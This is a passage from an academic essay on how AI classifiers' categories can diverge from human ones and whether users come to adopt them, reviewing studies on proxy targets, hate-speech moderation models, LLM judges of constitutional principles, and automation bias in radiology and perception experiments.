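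Lange's rule defaults to deference, which makes it closer to preemptionism than his description suggests. A preemptionist could probably accept the first three exceptions, because they all concern whether the system deserves its authority. The disagreement is over the fourth, which lets the moderator keep a veiled threat in her pile because she can see something in it that the classifier has missed.

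Hijacking destroys that exception. While the moderator still has her own concept of a threat, a post about somebody's daughter's school strikes her as threatening, and she notices that the classifier has labelled it harmless. Once her concept has changed, the post looks harmless to her too, so she has no contrary reason to weigh. She would then have to depend on the other three exceptions, which someone else can point out to her. The total evidence view is therefore useful to a person whose concept is intact, and following it early may help preserve the concept. It is much less useful to someone who has relied on the tool for years, or who has four seconds for each post.

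Both views also assume that the user and the system are answering the same question. Like the accuracy figure based on user reports, a track record cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as a threat, so the user needs some way to compare the two categories. Some philosophers deny that there is one. According to O'Madagain, Jerry Fodor held that no set of concepts is better than another, just as no language is more correct than another. O'Madagain replies that biologists were surely right to stop classifying whales as fish. On an account he developed with Paul Égré, a good concept covers many things, so that learning about one tells us about many, and those things are alike, so that our conclusions are probably true. If we see one bluebird lay a blue egg, we can reasonably infer that bluebirds do, but not that all birds do. O'Madagain concludes that we often have a duty to adopt the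 concepts of people who know more than we do, and to keep using them in our own thinking after the conversation ends.

The same test applies to the moderator's two piles. All 20 posts in her pile come from people who might do harm. The classifier's pile has 30 posts, but half are jokes between friends, so "whoever wrote this may act on it" is true of every post in her pile but only half of those in the classifier's. She has no duty to defer to the classifier here, and she could find that out by reading the posts, without knowing how it calculates its scores.

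## Tests of the categories that systems apply

The moderator example was hypothetical, and it assumed that the classifier's category was worse than the moderator's. Researchers have to test whether this is true of a real system. They have done so by comparing the system's labels with human labels, with other systems' labels, or with facts about the people it sorted. Such comparisons can show that a system sorts cases differently or badly. They don't track people who use the system at work, so they cannot show that a person's judgement, threshold or concept has changed.

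### How a category comes apart from its label

A classifier's developers decide what it should predict, what to ask the people who label the examples, how to combine their answers, and where to set the threshold. Any of these decisions can make the program apply a category that does not match its name.

Choosing what to predict often means choosing a proxy label. John-Mathews and Cardon (2023), in *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI*, give the example of a designer who wants a hiring program to find intelligent, motivated and competent applicants. No file records those qualities, so the designer has to approximate them. A firm might train the program on which past recruits it promoted. The program will then learn whatever gets people promoted at that firm, which could include having gone to the same university as the boss.

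Instructions to annotators, the people who label examples for training, matter just as much. The same post will get different answers to "Is this a threat?", "Does this contain violent language?" and "Should we remove this?" Vague instructions leave annotators to fill in the meaning themselves. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, argue that "stereotyping" is vague in this way. A common definition is a fixed, overgeneralised belief about a group, but this doesn't specify what such a belief looks like in a sentence. People who build tests for stereotyping therefore rely on intuition, politics and experience, and their tests vary considerably.

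Annotators also disagree, but developers usually want one label per post. Suppose three annotators read three posts. Ana marks posts 1 and 2 as threats, Ben marks 2 and 3, and Cleo marks 1 and 3. Each post has two votes out of three, so a majority rule labels all three as threats, although each annotator marked only two. The classifier will learn a category that none of the three people has. Majority labels also omit the margin of the vote, so a post labelled a threat by six votes to four looks the same in the training data as one labelled a threat by ten to none.

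The threshold often depends on something unrelated to the word's meaning, such as staff time. A hospital that can offer extra nursing to 3 per cent of its patients will set its threshold at the top 3 per cent, however many patients need it.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from a hospital. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The program used a year of insurance data to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for a special care programme.

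Obermeyer and colleagues used the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to compare the scores with how ill the patients were. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Around the cut-off for the programme, they had on average 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. The reason was that the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the gap would have raised the Black share of the patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

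The program predicted costs well, and about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked its accuracy against its own target would have found little wrong. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the program would still have admitted patients in order of predicted cost. Changing the target helped. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, the Black share of the highest-scoring group was 14.1 per cent for a model that predicted cost and 26.7 per cent for one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the program's manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 per cent.

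An insurer could have used the original scores to forecast its spending, but they were defective for a hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients.

### Describing and judging

Developers can ask annotators the wrong question even when the target is sensible. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a common shortcut. If a school bans meals that are high in sugar, for example, a developer could ask annotators which photographed meals are high in sugar and have the program classify those as violations. The annotators don't have to judge whether a meal breaks the rule, which makes the labels cheaper and seemingly more objective.

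The experiment used four invented codes, each prohibiting three features: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and an online forum's rules about comments. Each code had a set of 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 online workers labelled each item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, workers saw no rule and said which of the three features were present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker ticked any of them. In the normative condition, workers read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

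They did not. Descriptions produced more violations under all four codes, by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Among the meals, 37.8 per cent received significantly different verdicts in the two conditions, rising to 63.3 per cent among those on which the describers had disagreed. Telling a further group what the descriptions were for did not close the gap, which suggests that it did not arise simply because the describers lacked context, such as whether a short skirt was worn to a party or to the office.

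Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on both sets of labels. Those trained on descriptions found more violations than human judges did under all four codes. The loss in performance was comparable to or greater than the loss from problems that developers routinely worry about, such as too little data.

The paper concludes that judging a violation is a holistic process, which we cannot split into finding the facts and applying a rule to them. There is a less dramatic explanation. People may call a pudding "high in sugar" quite freely when nothing depends on it, and want more sugar before they accuse the cook of breaking a rule. In that case the two groups share a concept and differ in their threshold, and it makes sense that the differences are most common among contentious meals. The workers who read the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features, which would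 fit either explanation. (They named the features only after giving a verdict, so the verdict may have influenced what they reported.)

Both studies looked at programs that had learned one task from one set of labels. Someone with posts to sort today is more likely to ask a general-purpose language model, which needs no labels for the task. The company that trained the model has already made most of the decisions that a classifier's developers would make, and the user may know nothing about them. Later work has therefore examined how language models apply contested terms, most often "hate speech".

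### "Hate speech" in language models

People do not agree on what hate speech is. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research papers, platforms' policies, official documents and two chatbots into 14 elements. Almost all of the definitions describe hostile communication towards a person or group because of characteristics attributed to that group. Only some add that hate speech can be implicit, or mention its consequences for society.

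Melis and colleagues then asked three small open models to sort texts from three datasets, 3,901 from each, sometimes with no definition and sometimes with one of many definitions that they had assembled from these elements. On one dataset, HateCheck, Llama 3 scored 84.8 out of 100 with no definition and 76.7 with the definition that the dataset's creators had used. That definition should have raised the score if the model was applying the definition it was given. (HateCheck may have been in its training data, which would inflate the first figure.) Mistral's model at first did best with no definition or with one that described merely offensive language, which suggests that its built-in category is close to offensiveness. It improved when the definition stated that hate can be implicit. The third model, Flan-T5, did better with any definition than with none.

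Users can therefore influence a model's category by describing their own, but they can't count on replacing it. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) found the same with four definitions. Models flagged more personal attacks when the definition covered individuals as well as groups, yet they relied more on their internal knowledge than on the wording of the definition. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) asked four models to adopt one of 16 personality types. The choice of personality affected the labels, and on one dataset most of the models often disagreed with the human labels in more than 70 per cent of cases. Random guesses among three labels would disagree only about 67 per cent of the time, so these models were probably using different category boundaries from the annotators, not just making mistakes.

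Melis and colleagues' most telling result concerns posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Llama 3, the best of the three models, misclassified 93.75 per cent of these. Hardly any moderator who wants to protect gay people would want to delete that post, even though people can disagree about where hate speech begins. The model seems to have reacted to the quoted words, much as the invented classifier reacted to "kill".

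In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) made a much larger comparison, testing seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general-purpose models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They filled templates of the form "All [group] are [insult]" with 125 groups, about 55 hostile phrases and an optional call to action. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and they added about 380,000 positive and neutral ones. Since every group appeared in the same hateful sentences, a system that scored two groups differently must have been responding to the groups' names. Template sentences lack the irony and coded language of real posts, so the results are weak evidence of how well the systems would do on an actual platform.

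Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service. These averages are hard to interpret on their own because the scores represent different things. Some systems report their confidence that a text breaks a policy, Perspective reports toxicity, and a general model gives a number when prompted for one. A score of 0.9 on one scale may mean no more than 0.6 on another. The services also use different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's service flags anything above 0.629, whereas the threshold for OpenAI's is about 0.40. The companies' documentation hardly explains how they chose these thresholds.

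It is more useful to check whether two systems rank the same sentences in the same order. The table gives average scores for two systems.

| Sentences | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.538 | 0.417 |
| Hateful, about Christians | 0.642 | 0.814 |
| Positive, but naming a group by a racial slur | 0.855 to 0.998 | 0.018 to 0.142 |

Claude gave its highest scores to sentences like "All [slur] are great people", which OpenAI's service scored lowest. Different scales or thresholds can't explain a reversed order, so the two systems applied different categories. Neither is plainly wrong, since a platform that wants no slurs at all would prefer Claude's ordering, while a forum whose members use a reclaimed slur about themselves might prefer OpenAI's.

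The threshold for hate speech also varied by group within the general models. Fasching and Lelkes asked these models for both a score and a yes-or-no answer, and estimated the score at which "no" became "yes" for each group. In GPT-4o and Claude, it was practically zero for sentences with certain slurs, so the models called nearly all of them hate speech. In Mistral Large, it ranged from about 0.4 for sentences about Christians to more than 0.6 for those with anti-Black slurs, though the second figure is unreliable because the model often refused to score slurs. A user who learned from one of these models where hate speech begins would learn different thresholds for different groups.

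Newer models have replaced most of these and may behave differently, but the general finding has held up so far. *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from several earlier studies that language models do not share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

### Judges of a constitution

AI companies also use language models to judge other models' replies. In a method called Constitutional AI, the company writes a list of principles, a model decides which replies follow them, and those decisions become training data. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests how far such judges agree. The researchers turned 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its model Claude into rules, and had five open models decide whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

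For 20 of the 56 rules, the five judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, they were not unanimous in more than 85 per cent. One of these requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other requires it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because one dissenter out of five is enough to break unanimity. If five judges each independently gave the more common answer nine times in ten, they would not be unanimous in 41 per cent of cases, rising to 86 per cent if they gave it two times in three. A single model that interpreted the rule oddly every time could have much the same effect. He and colleagues also use a finer measure, the entropy of the verdicts, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of judges who say that a reply complies.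 The entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

Some of the disagreement comes from how broadly a model reads a rule. He and colleagues told each judge to read the rules broadly, then narrowly, and picked out the conversations in which this reversed its verdict. They then checked which reading matched the verdict it gave without such instructions. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but this varied by rule. They read "minimize existential risks for humanity" broadly in practically every case, and most of them read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. Some of the disagreement may also arise because most conversations with a chatbot are about ordinary things, and it is unclear what it would mean for advice on a spreadsheet to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

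He and colleagues also tested the five most divisive rules on 5,000 conversations, giving the judges one of 12 principles of interpretation borrowed from law. Most of the principles increased agreement, though for some rules only a few did. More agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, since an instruction to answer "complies" every time would reduce the entropy to zero.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the disagreement shows the rule has several defensible readings, over which reasonable people also differ, so they object to treating it as noise. They would be more worried if all five models had agreed, because everyone would then mistake one reading for the only possible one.

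### What disagreement can show

Suppose two systems disagree about whether 30 posts out of 100 are hate speech. Whatever definition of hate speech a user has in mind, if it decides every post, exactly one system is wrong about each of those 30. Their mistakes therefore add up to at least 30, so at least one system is wrong about 15 or more posts. In general, if two systems disagree on a share d of cases, their error rates add up to at least d under any definition that decides every case.

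This result matters because it means that a platform cannot pick a system at random and expect it to match the platform's own policy. But it does not show which system is at fault. The moderator and the invented classifier also disagreed on 20 posts, and all 20 mistakes happened to be the classifier's. Agreement does not show that systems are right either, since they can share a fault, and systems that learn from similar data probably will. The calculation does not apply to borderline cases, where neither answer is a mistake.

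Whether a high score is an error depends on the definition of hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for their positive control sentences as false positives. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as speech that disparages people for characteristics such as race, so Mistral's service was wrong by their definition. But many platforms would want to know about users who praise the Klan.

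### A better category than the doctors'

Comparing a system with human experts can fail as a test of its categories, because the experts' own category may be defective. Pierson and colleagues (2021) give an example in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee by looking for particular kinds of damage on an X-ray, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than White patients whose knees have the same grade. One explanation was that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

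Pierson and colleagues trained a program on knee X-rays from a study of several thousand people to predict how much pain each patient reported, instead of the doctors' grades. Among patients not used in training, the program's predictions accounted for 43 per cent of the racial difference in pain, compared with 9 per cent for the standard grades. Much of the pain therefore had a visible source in the knee that the standard scale did not register. The result depended on training the program on a racially and socially diverse group of patients.

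If the developers had used the doctors' grades as the target, as is usual, a perfect program would have missed what the doctors missed and still got the top score in a test against those grades. Unthinkingly adopting the pain-trained program's way of seeing knees would be good luck for a doctor rather than hijacking.

The choice of target had a harmful effect in the hospital program and a beneficial one in this study. The researchers could tell which had happened because they had evidence that did not come from the labels, namely chronic illnesses in the first case and patients' own reports of pain in the second. A test for a defective category needs evidence of this kind that closely matches the user's purpose. A surgeon deciding whose knee to replace wants to know who will be better off afterwards. Predicted pain is relevant, but only the results of operations could show that sorting patients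 by it improves the decision.

Researchers can't look up whether a post is hate speech in the way they can look up whether a patient has a chronic illness. A platform can still write down the purpose of its rule and check whether a system serves that purpose on the posts where the system and the platform's moderators disagree. Balagopalan and colleagues' comparison with people who had read the rule is a reasonable substitute when the rule is meant to enforce a community's own standards. It would be a poor substitute if the community's judgement needed correcting, as with the knees.

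### Labels for people in photographs

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), the researcher Kate Crawford doubts that better measurement can repair classification. *Ethics and AI Classification* (Brown, 2025) analyses her main example, ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University developed it in 2009, and it led to several breakthroughs in object recognition. Its creators took their labels from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid online workers to match them with images, at about fifty a minute. The labels included "apple" and "airplane", but also "alcoholic", "crazy" and "hooker", which workers attached to photographs of strangers.

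After ten years and a good deal of public criticism, ImageNet's team asked twelve graduate students to flag offensive or sensitive labels, and removed about 56 per cent of the categories for people. Crawford thinks this missed the point. ImageNet also had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", which nobody would call offensive. But a photograph doesn't show academic rank, and more careful annotators and a better threshold wouldn't change that. A classifier that learned to tell the two apart would have to go by something else, such as age or clothes.

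Brown finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter, and thinks that she never quite decides between them. Three of them leave room for a solution:

- designers can correct biased categories if they take enough care;
- the categories will improve only when society deals with the injustices behind them;
- people cannot be reduced to things.

The remaining two arguments do not. One is that dividing the world into categories is always an exercise of power. Brown thinks Crawford defends this argument most emphatically. The other is that AI classification brings a technical worldview, which turns complicated cultural material into a single answer that looks objective.

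The two pessimistic arguments apply to every category, so they do not help identify a defective one. If all classification distorts, then so does the moderator's own concept of a threat, and she still needs to know whether her concept or the system's leaves more people in danger. The argument from power is more useful as a reminder to ask whose purpose a category serves. For example, a program that ranks patients by expense serves the interests of whoever pays for their care.

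Brown sees AI as distinctive because its technical processes hide the people who decided how to classify things. As with any classification, they could have decided differently, but an AI system's categories can look like divisions in nature. Crawford calls this air of authority "enchanted determinism". Brown thinks that most people find it hard to resist, but testing a classifier cannot confirm this because it is a claim about users.

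## Experiments on whether people adopt a system's categories

In a typical experiment to test whether people accept an AI system's labels, participants sort cases with help from a system that makes mistakes, and researchers count how often they repeat those mistakes. To find out whether participants have also adopted the category behind the labels, researchers have to take the system away and see which cases participants now sort differently.

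### Separating a threshold from an ability

Someone who has used a classifier may wrongly flag more posts afterwards because she now needs less evidence to flag one, or because she has become worse at telling threats from harmless posts. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It assumes that each post gives her some amount of evidence that it is a threat, and that she flags the post if the evidence passes her threshold. Threats usually give more evidence than harmless posts, but the two groups overlap, so wherever she sets her threshold, she will miss some threats or flag some harmless posts. The hit rate, H, is the share of threats she flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless posts she flags.

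If the evidence from each group follows a bell curve, and the curves are equally wide, these rates give two further numbers:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), which measures how far apart the two curves are;
- the criterion, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], which measures how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between them.

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means a moderator leans towards saying "threat". Suppose she reads 100 threats and 100 harmless posts before using a classifier, and a similar batch afterwards.

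| | Threats flagged | Harmless posts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After, with a lower threshold | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| After, with less ability to tell them apart | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

Her false alarms rise from 16 to 31 in both cases. If she has lowered her threshold, she also catches more threats, and d′ stays the same. If her ability has declined, she catches fewer threats, and c stays the same.

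Neither d′ nor c can show that a concept has changed, because both depend on an answer key for which posts are threats. In the invented example, the moderator who came to judge posts by violent words later flagged 15 of the 20 threats in a batch and 12 of the 80 other posts, which gives a d′ of 1.7. She used to make no mistakes, so her ability seems to have declined. But if we use the classifier's labels as the key, she flagged 27 of the 30 posts it would flag and none of the other 70. She is still good at sorting posts, but now sorts them by the classifier's rule. If she were just tired, she would do badly by either key. A change in c is ambiguous too, since a concept that has widened to include jokes can raise both rates, just as a lower threshold does.

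### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Many of the experiments come from radiology, where doctors already sort images into standard categories. For mammograms they use the BI-RADS scale, on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

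Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but for only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers chose the right category for 81.3 and 24.8 per cent respectively, and very experienced readers for 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

These differences do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers did not compare these readings with readings done without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced readers would have got 60 per cent right alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and correct ones raised it by 20. If they would have got 75 per cent right, the reduction was 55 points and the gain only 5. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying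 the figures directly to hospitals, because the experiment measured how doctors respond to supposed advice from an algorithm, not how they work with a real tool.

The radiologists' judgements changed with the suggestions they were shown, but nobody tested how they read mammograms after the suggestions stopped.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison, though for a different task. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected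 doctors better here than in the mammography experiment, but 30 readings per group is weak evidence that experts are immune.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with cancer that the AI had marked as clear. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This makes it unlikely that a change in their categories explains the result, since a radiologist who barely looks at a lesion has hardly judged it.

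In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who revised a category after seeing the AI's output were about equally likely to say that it had pointed out something they had missed or that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Those who changed only how confident they were mainly cited trust. A trainee who looks again and now sees a lesion has judged the case for herself, whereas one who defers without seeing anything new is closer to hijacking, though she may have good reason to trust the tool.

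Language models may make deference more tempting because they can explain a label in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but notes that the studies it found had not tested it directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes closer to testing it, by giving trainee radiologists a language model's numerical risk estimate with a written interpretation. It counts every answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias. This includes mistakes the trainees would have made anyway, so the count has to be compared with their unaided answers. Like the other radiology experiments, it measures the judgements people make while they can see the AI's answer.

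### Mistakes that continue without the system

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) removed the AI system partway through the task. They invented a disease, Lindsay Syndrome, and showed participants pictures of "tissue samples", which were grids of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and negative otherwise. The other half learned the opposite rule, but this report describes the first version. All participants had to pass a practice round before the experiment began.

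Some participants then saw a label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The label was always correct except on samples with 40 per cent dark cells, which the AI always called positive. These made up 10 of the 60 samples. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels got an average of 2.21 of these ten wrong, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. The difference is 0.59 standard deviations. (Psychologists call this measure Cohen's d and usually describe a value around 0.5 as medium.)

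The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone sorted alone. In the third, 197 people did half the task with the AI and half without, in one order or the other. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, later repeated the test with a new control group that never had any help. That paper's main purpose was to test warnings, so the table leaves out participants who used the AI after reading one. The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

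| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, third | With AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was removed, at several times the rate of people who had worked alone. Tiredness does not explain this, because people who worked alone throughout hardly got worse. Samples with 40 per cent dark cells were harder to classify than the others, but this does not explain the mistakes either, because when the AI misclassified samples with 60 per cent dark cells in the 2026 experiment, participants made their mistakes on those samples instead.

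This is the best experimental evidence of carry-over among the studies discussed here. Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start paying attention again after letting the AI do the work, or they may have learned a new criterion from its labels. Vicente and Matute think the third 2023 experiment supports learning, because mistakes did not fall significantly when the AI was switched off. But mistakes fell by about half in the second 2023 experiment and by nearly a third in the 2026 experiment, so both explanations remain possible.

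In the unaided phase of the second experiment, the group that had used the AI misclassified 18 per cent of the samples with 40 per cent dark cells, but only 2 per cent of those with 60 per cent. (For people who had worked alone throughout, the figures were 5 and 3 per cent.) Both kinds of sample are equally close to the dividing line, so people who were not paying attention should have got both kinds wrong. The AI group's mistakes were mostly on one side of the line, as we would expect if their threshold had moved.

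A moved threshold also explains a result that Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the bias had spread to new cases. The unaided phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule did not cover and the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI called an average of 2.91 of these positive, compared with 2.15 in the control group. In the third experiment the figures were 3.72 and 2.65. The AI gave the same labels as a program that accurately applied a threshold somewhere between 30 and 40 per cent dark cells. Anyone who had adopted that threshold would call a sample with 50 per cent dark cells positive without learning anything more.

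The grade is therefore a changed threshold. The experiment could hardly have shown a changed concept, because the samples differed only in their proportion of dark cells, and nobody asked participants what they now took the syndrome to be. Participants also differed widely from one another. In the second experiment, the average error rate was 18 per cent, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. The standard deviation would have been about 17 points if everyone had been equally likely to make each mistake. Some participants evidently kept following the AI's rule, while many others dropped it or had never adopted it.

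It is less clear that these participants were hijacked. They had learned the rule for Lindsay Syndrome only a few minutes earlier, whereas a doctor or moderator has a settled concept. Most also noticed that the AI made mistakes (58 per cent of those who used it in the second experiment, and 81 per cent of participants in the third). Someone who noticed that it always classified a certain kind of sample as positive might have inferred that it was using information about the disease that the instructions had left out. That inference would have been wrong, but the person would still have judged the AI's category to be better, so the fourth condition would not be met.

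We also don't know how long the effect lasts. Vicente and Matute write in their first paper that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but the unaided phase came directly after the phase with AI, and the whole 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes. Some radiology studies leave much longer gaps. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists assessed mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Testing whether the effect lasts would require the opposite order, with AI first and the unaided reading weeks later.

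### Learning from an AI's answers

In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people saw the AI's label and the sample together. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had participants answer before they saw the AI's answer, so they could not copy it. Participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and said whether the faces in each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

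The AI in this experiment was a neural network trained on 5,000 answers from 50 participants. The participants had answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, and the network did so 65 per cent of the time. It exaggerated their bias because their answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced that bias without exaggerating it. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time, because the bias was the only pattern it could use.

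Fifty new participants first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The proportion of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block to 61.4 per cent in the last. It averaged 56.3 per cent over all the blocks, 0.84 standard deviations higher than when they worked alone.

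Other groups of 50 received answers from people instead of the network, or received false information about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | Their own "more sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
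| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Participants were much more willing to change an answer if they believed an AI disagreed with them, whether or not one did, which suggests deference. Participants who thought they were dealing with another person still drifted towards the network's answers, so they could learn its bias without deferring to AI. The network may have been easier to learn from because its answers were less noisy than people's and leaned further towards "sad". The people who took its place said "more sad" only 54.8 per cent of the time.

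The drift is best classed as a changed threshold. If participants had only become worse at reading faces, they would have guessed more often, but guessing doesn't favour "sad". They may also have begun to anticipate the network's answer to avoid disagreeing with it. The experiment had no final block without the network, which would have helped to settle this, so it does not show carry-over in the strict sense. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effect lasts.

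Glickman and Sharot found a similar drift in a second task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 percentage points on average. Participants' own estimates were 2.7 points too high while they worked with it, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. Another 50 people, who used only this algorithm and used it for longer, came to overestimate by about 5 points. These effects were small compared with the algorithm's own error. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two had equal influence by the researchers' measures.

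*Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, an earlier experiment on emotion, supports the same conclusion. People who saw an AI's biased estimates of how others felt shifted their own impressions of those people in the same direction. Because the estimates were in view, the experiment shows that people's judgements changed, but not how they would have judged without the estimates.

### Changing the examples instead of the labels

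If concepts are records of experience, a system should be able to change a concept without labelling anything, by changing which examples people see. Glickman and Sharot tested something close to this with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up about 44 per cent of financial managers.

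Participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, looked at the program's images for a second and a half each, and then did it another 100 times. They picked the White man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent.

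Participants no longer saw the images when they made their second set of choices, so the effect carried over, at least within one session. Whether their concept of a financial manager changed depends on one's theory of concepts. If a concept includes what people consider typical of a category, then it changed slightly. But participants were asked who was *likely* to be a financial manager, and they could revise that estimate without changing their view of what a financial manager is, so it is safest to call this a changed judgement.

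People can also start to apply a category more broadly when its members become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed participants a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, they began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it.

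The participants are not deferring to anyone, since nobody offers them a label. A classifier could create the same conditions by removing cases before anyone sees them. Suppose the invented classifier automatically deletes the 30 posts it considers threats. The moderator's queue shrinks to 70 posts, and the only real threats left are the five veiled ones, so the share of threats falls from 20 to about 7 per cent. She may then start to count vague menace ("he'd better watch himself") as a threat. This would not be epistemic hijacking as defined here, because the classifier does not flag vague menace and so would have changed her category without making it more like its own.

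The effect could also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that many earlier experiments, mostly on visual search, found that people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. In such tasks people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas in the dot task they become more willing. So we can't predict from prevalence alone whether the moderator will flag vague menace or overlook more of the veiled threats. That may depend on whether her work is more like classifying one dot at a time or searching a crowded picture.

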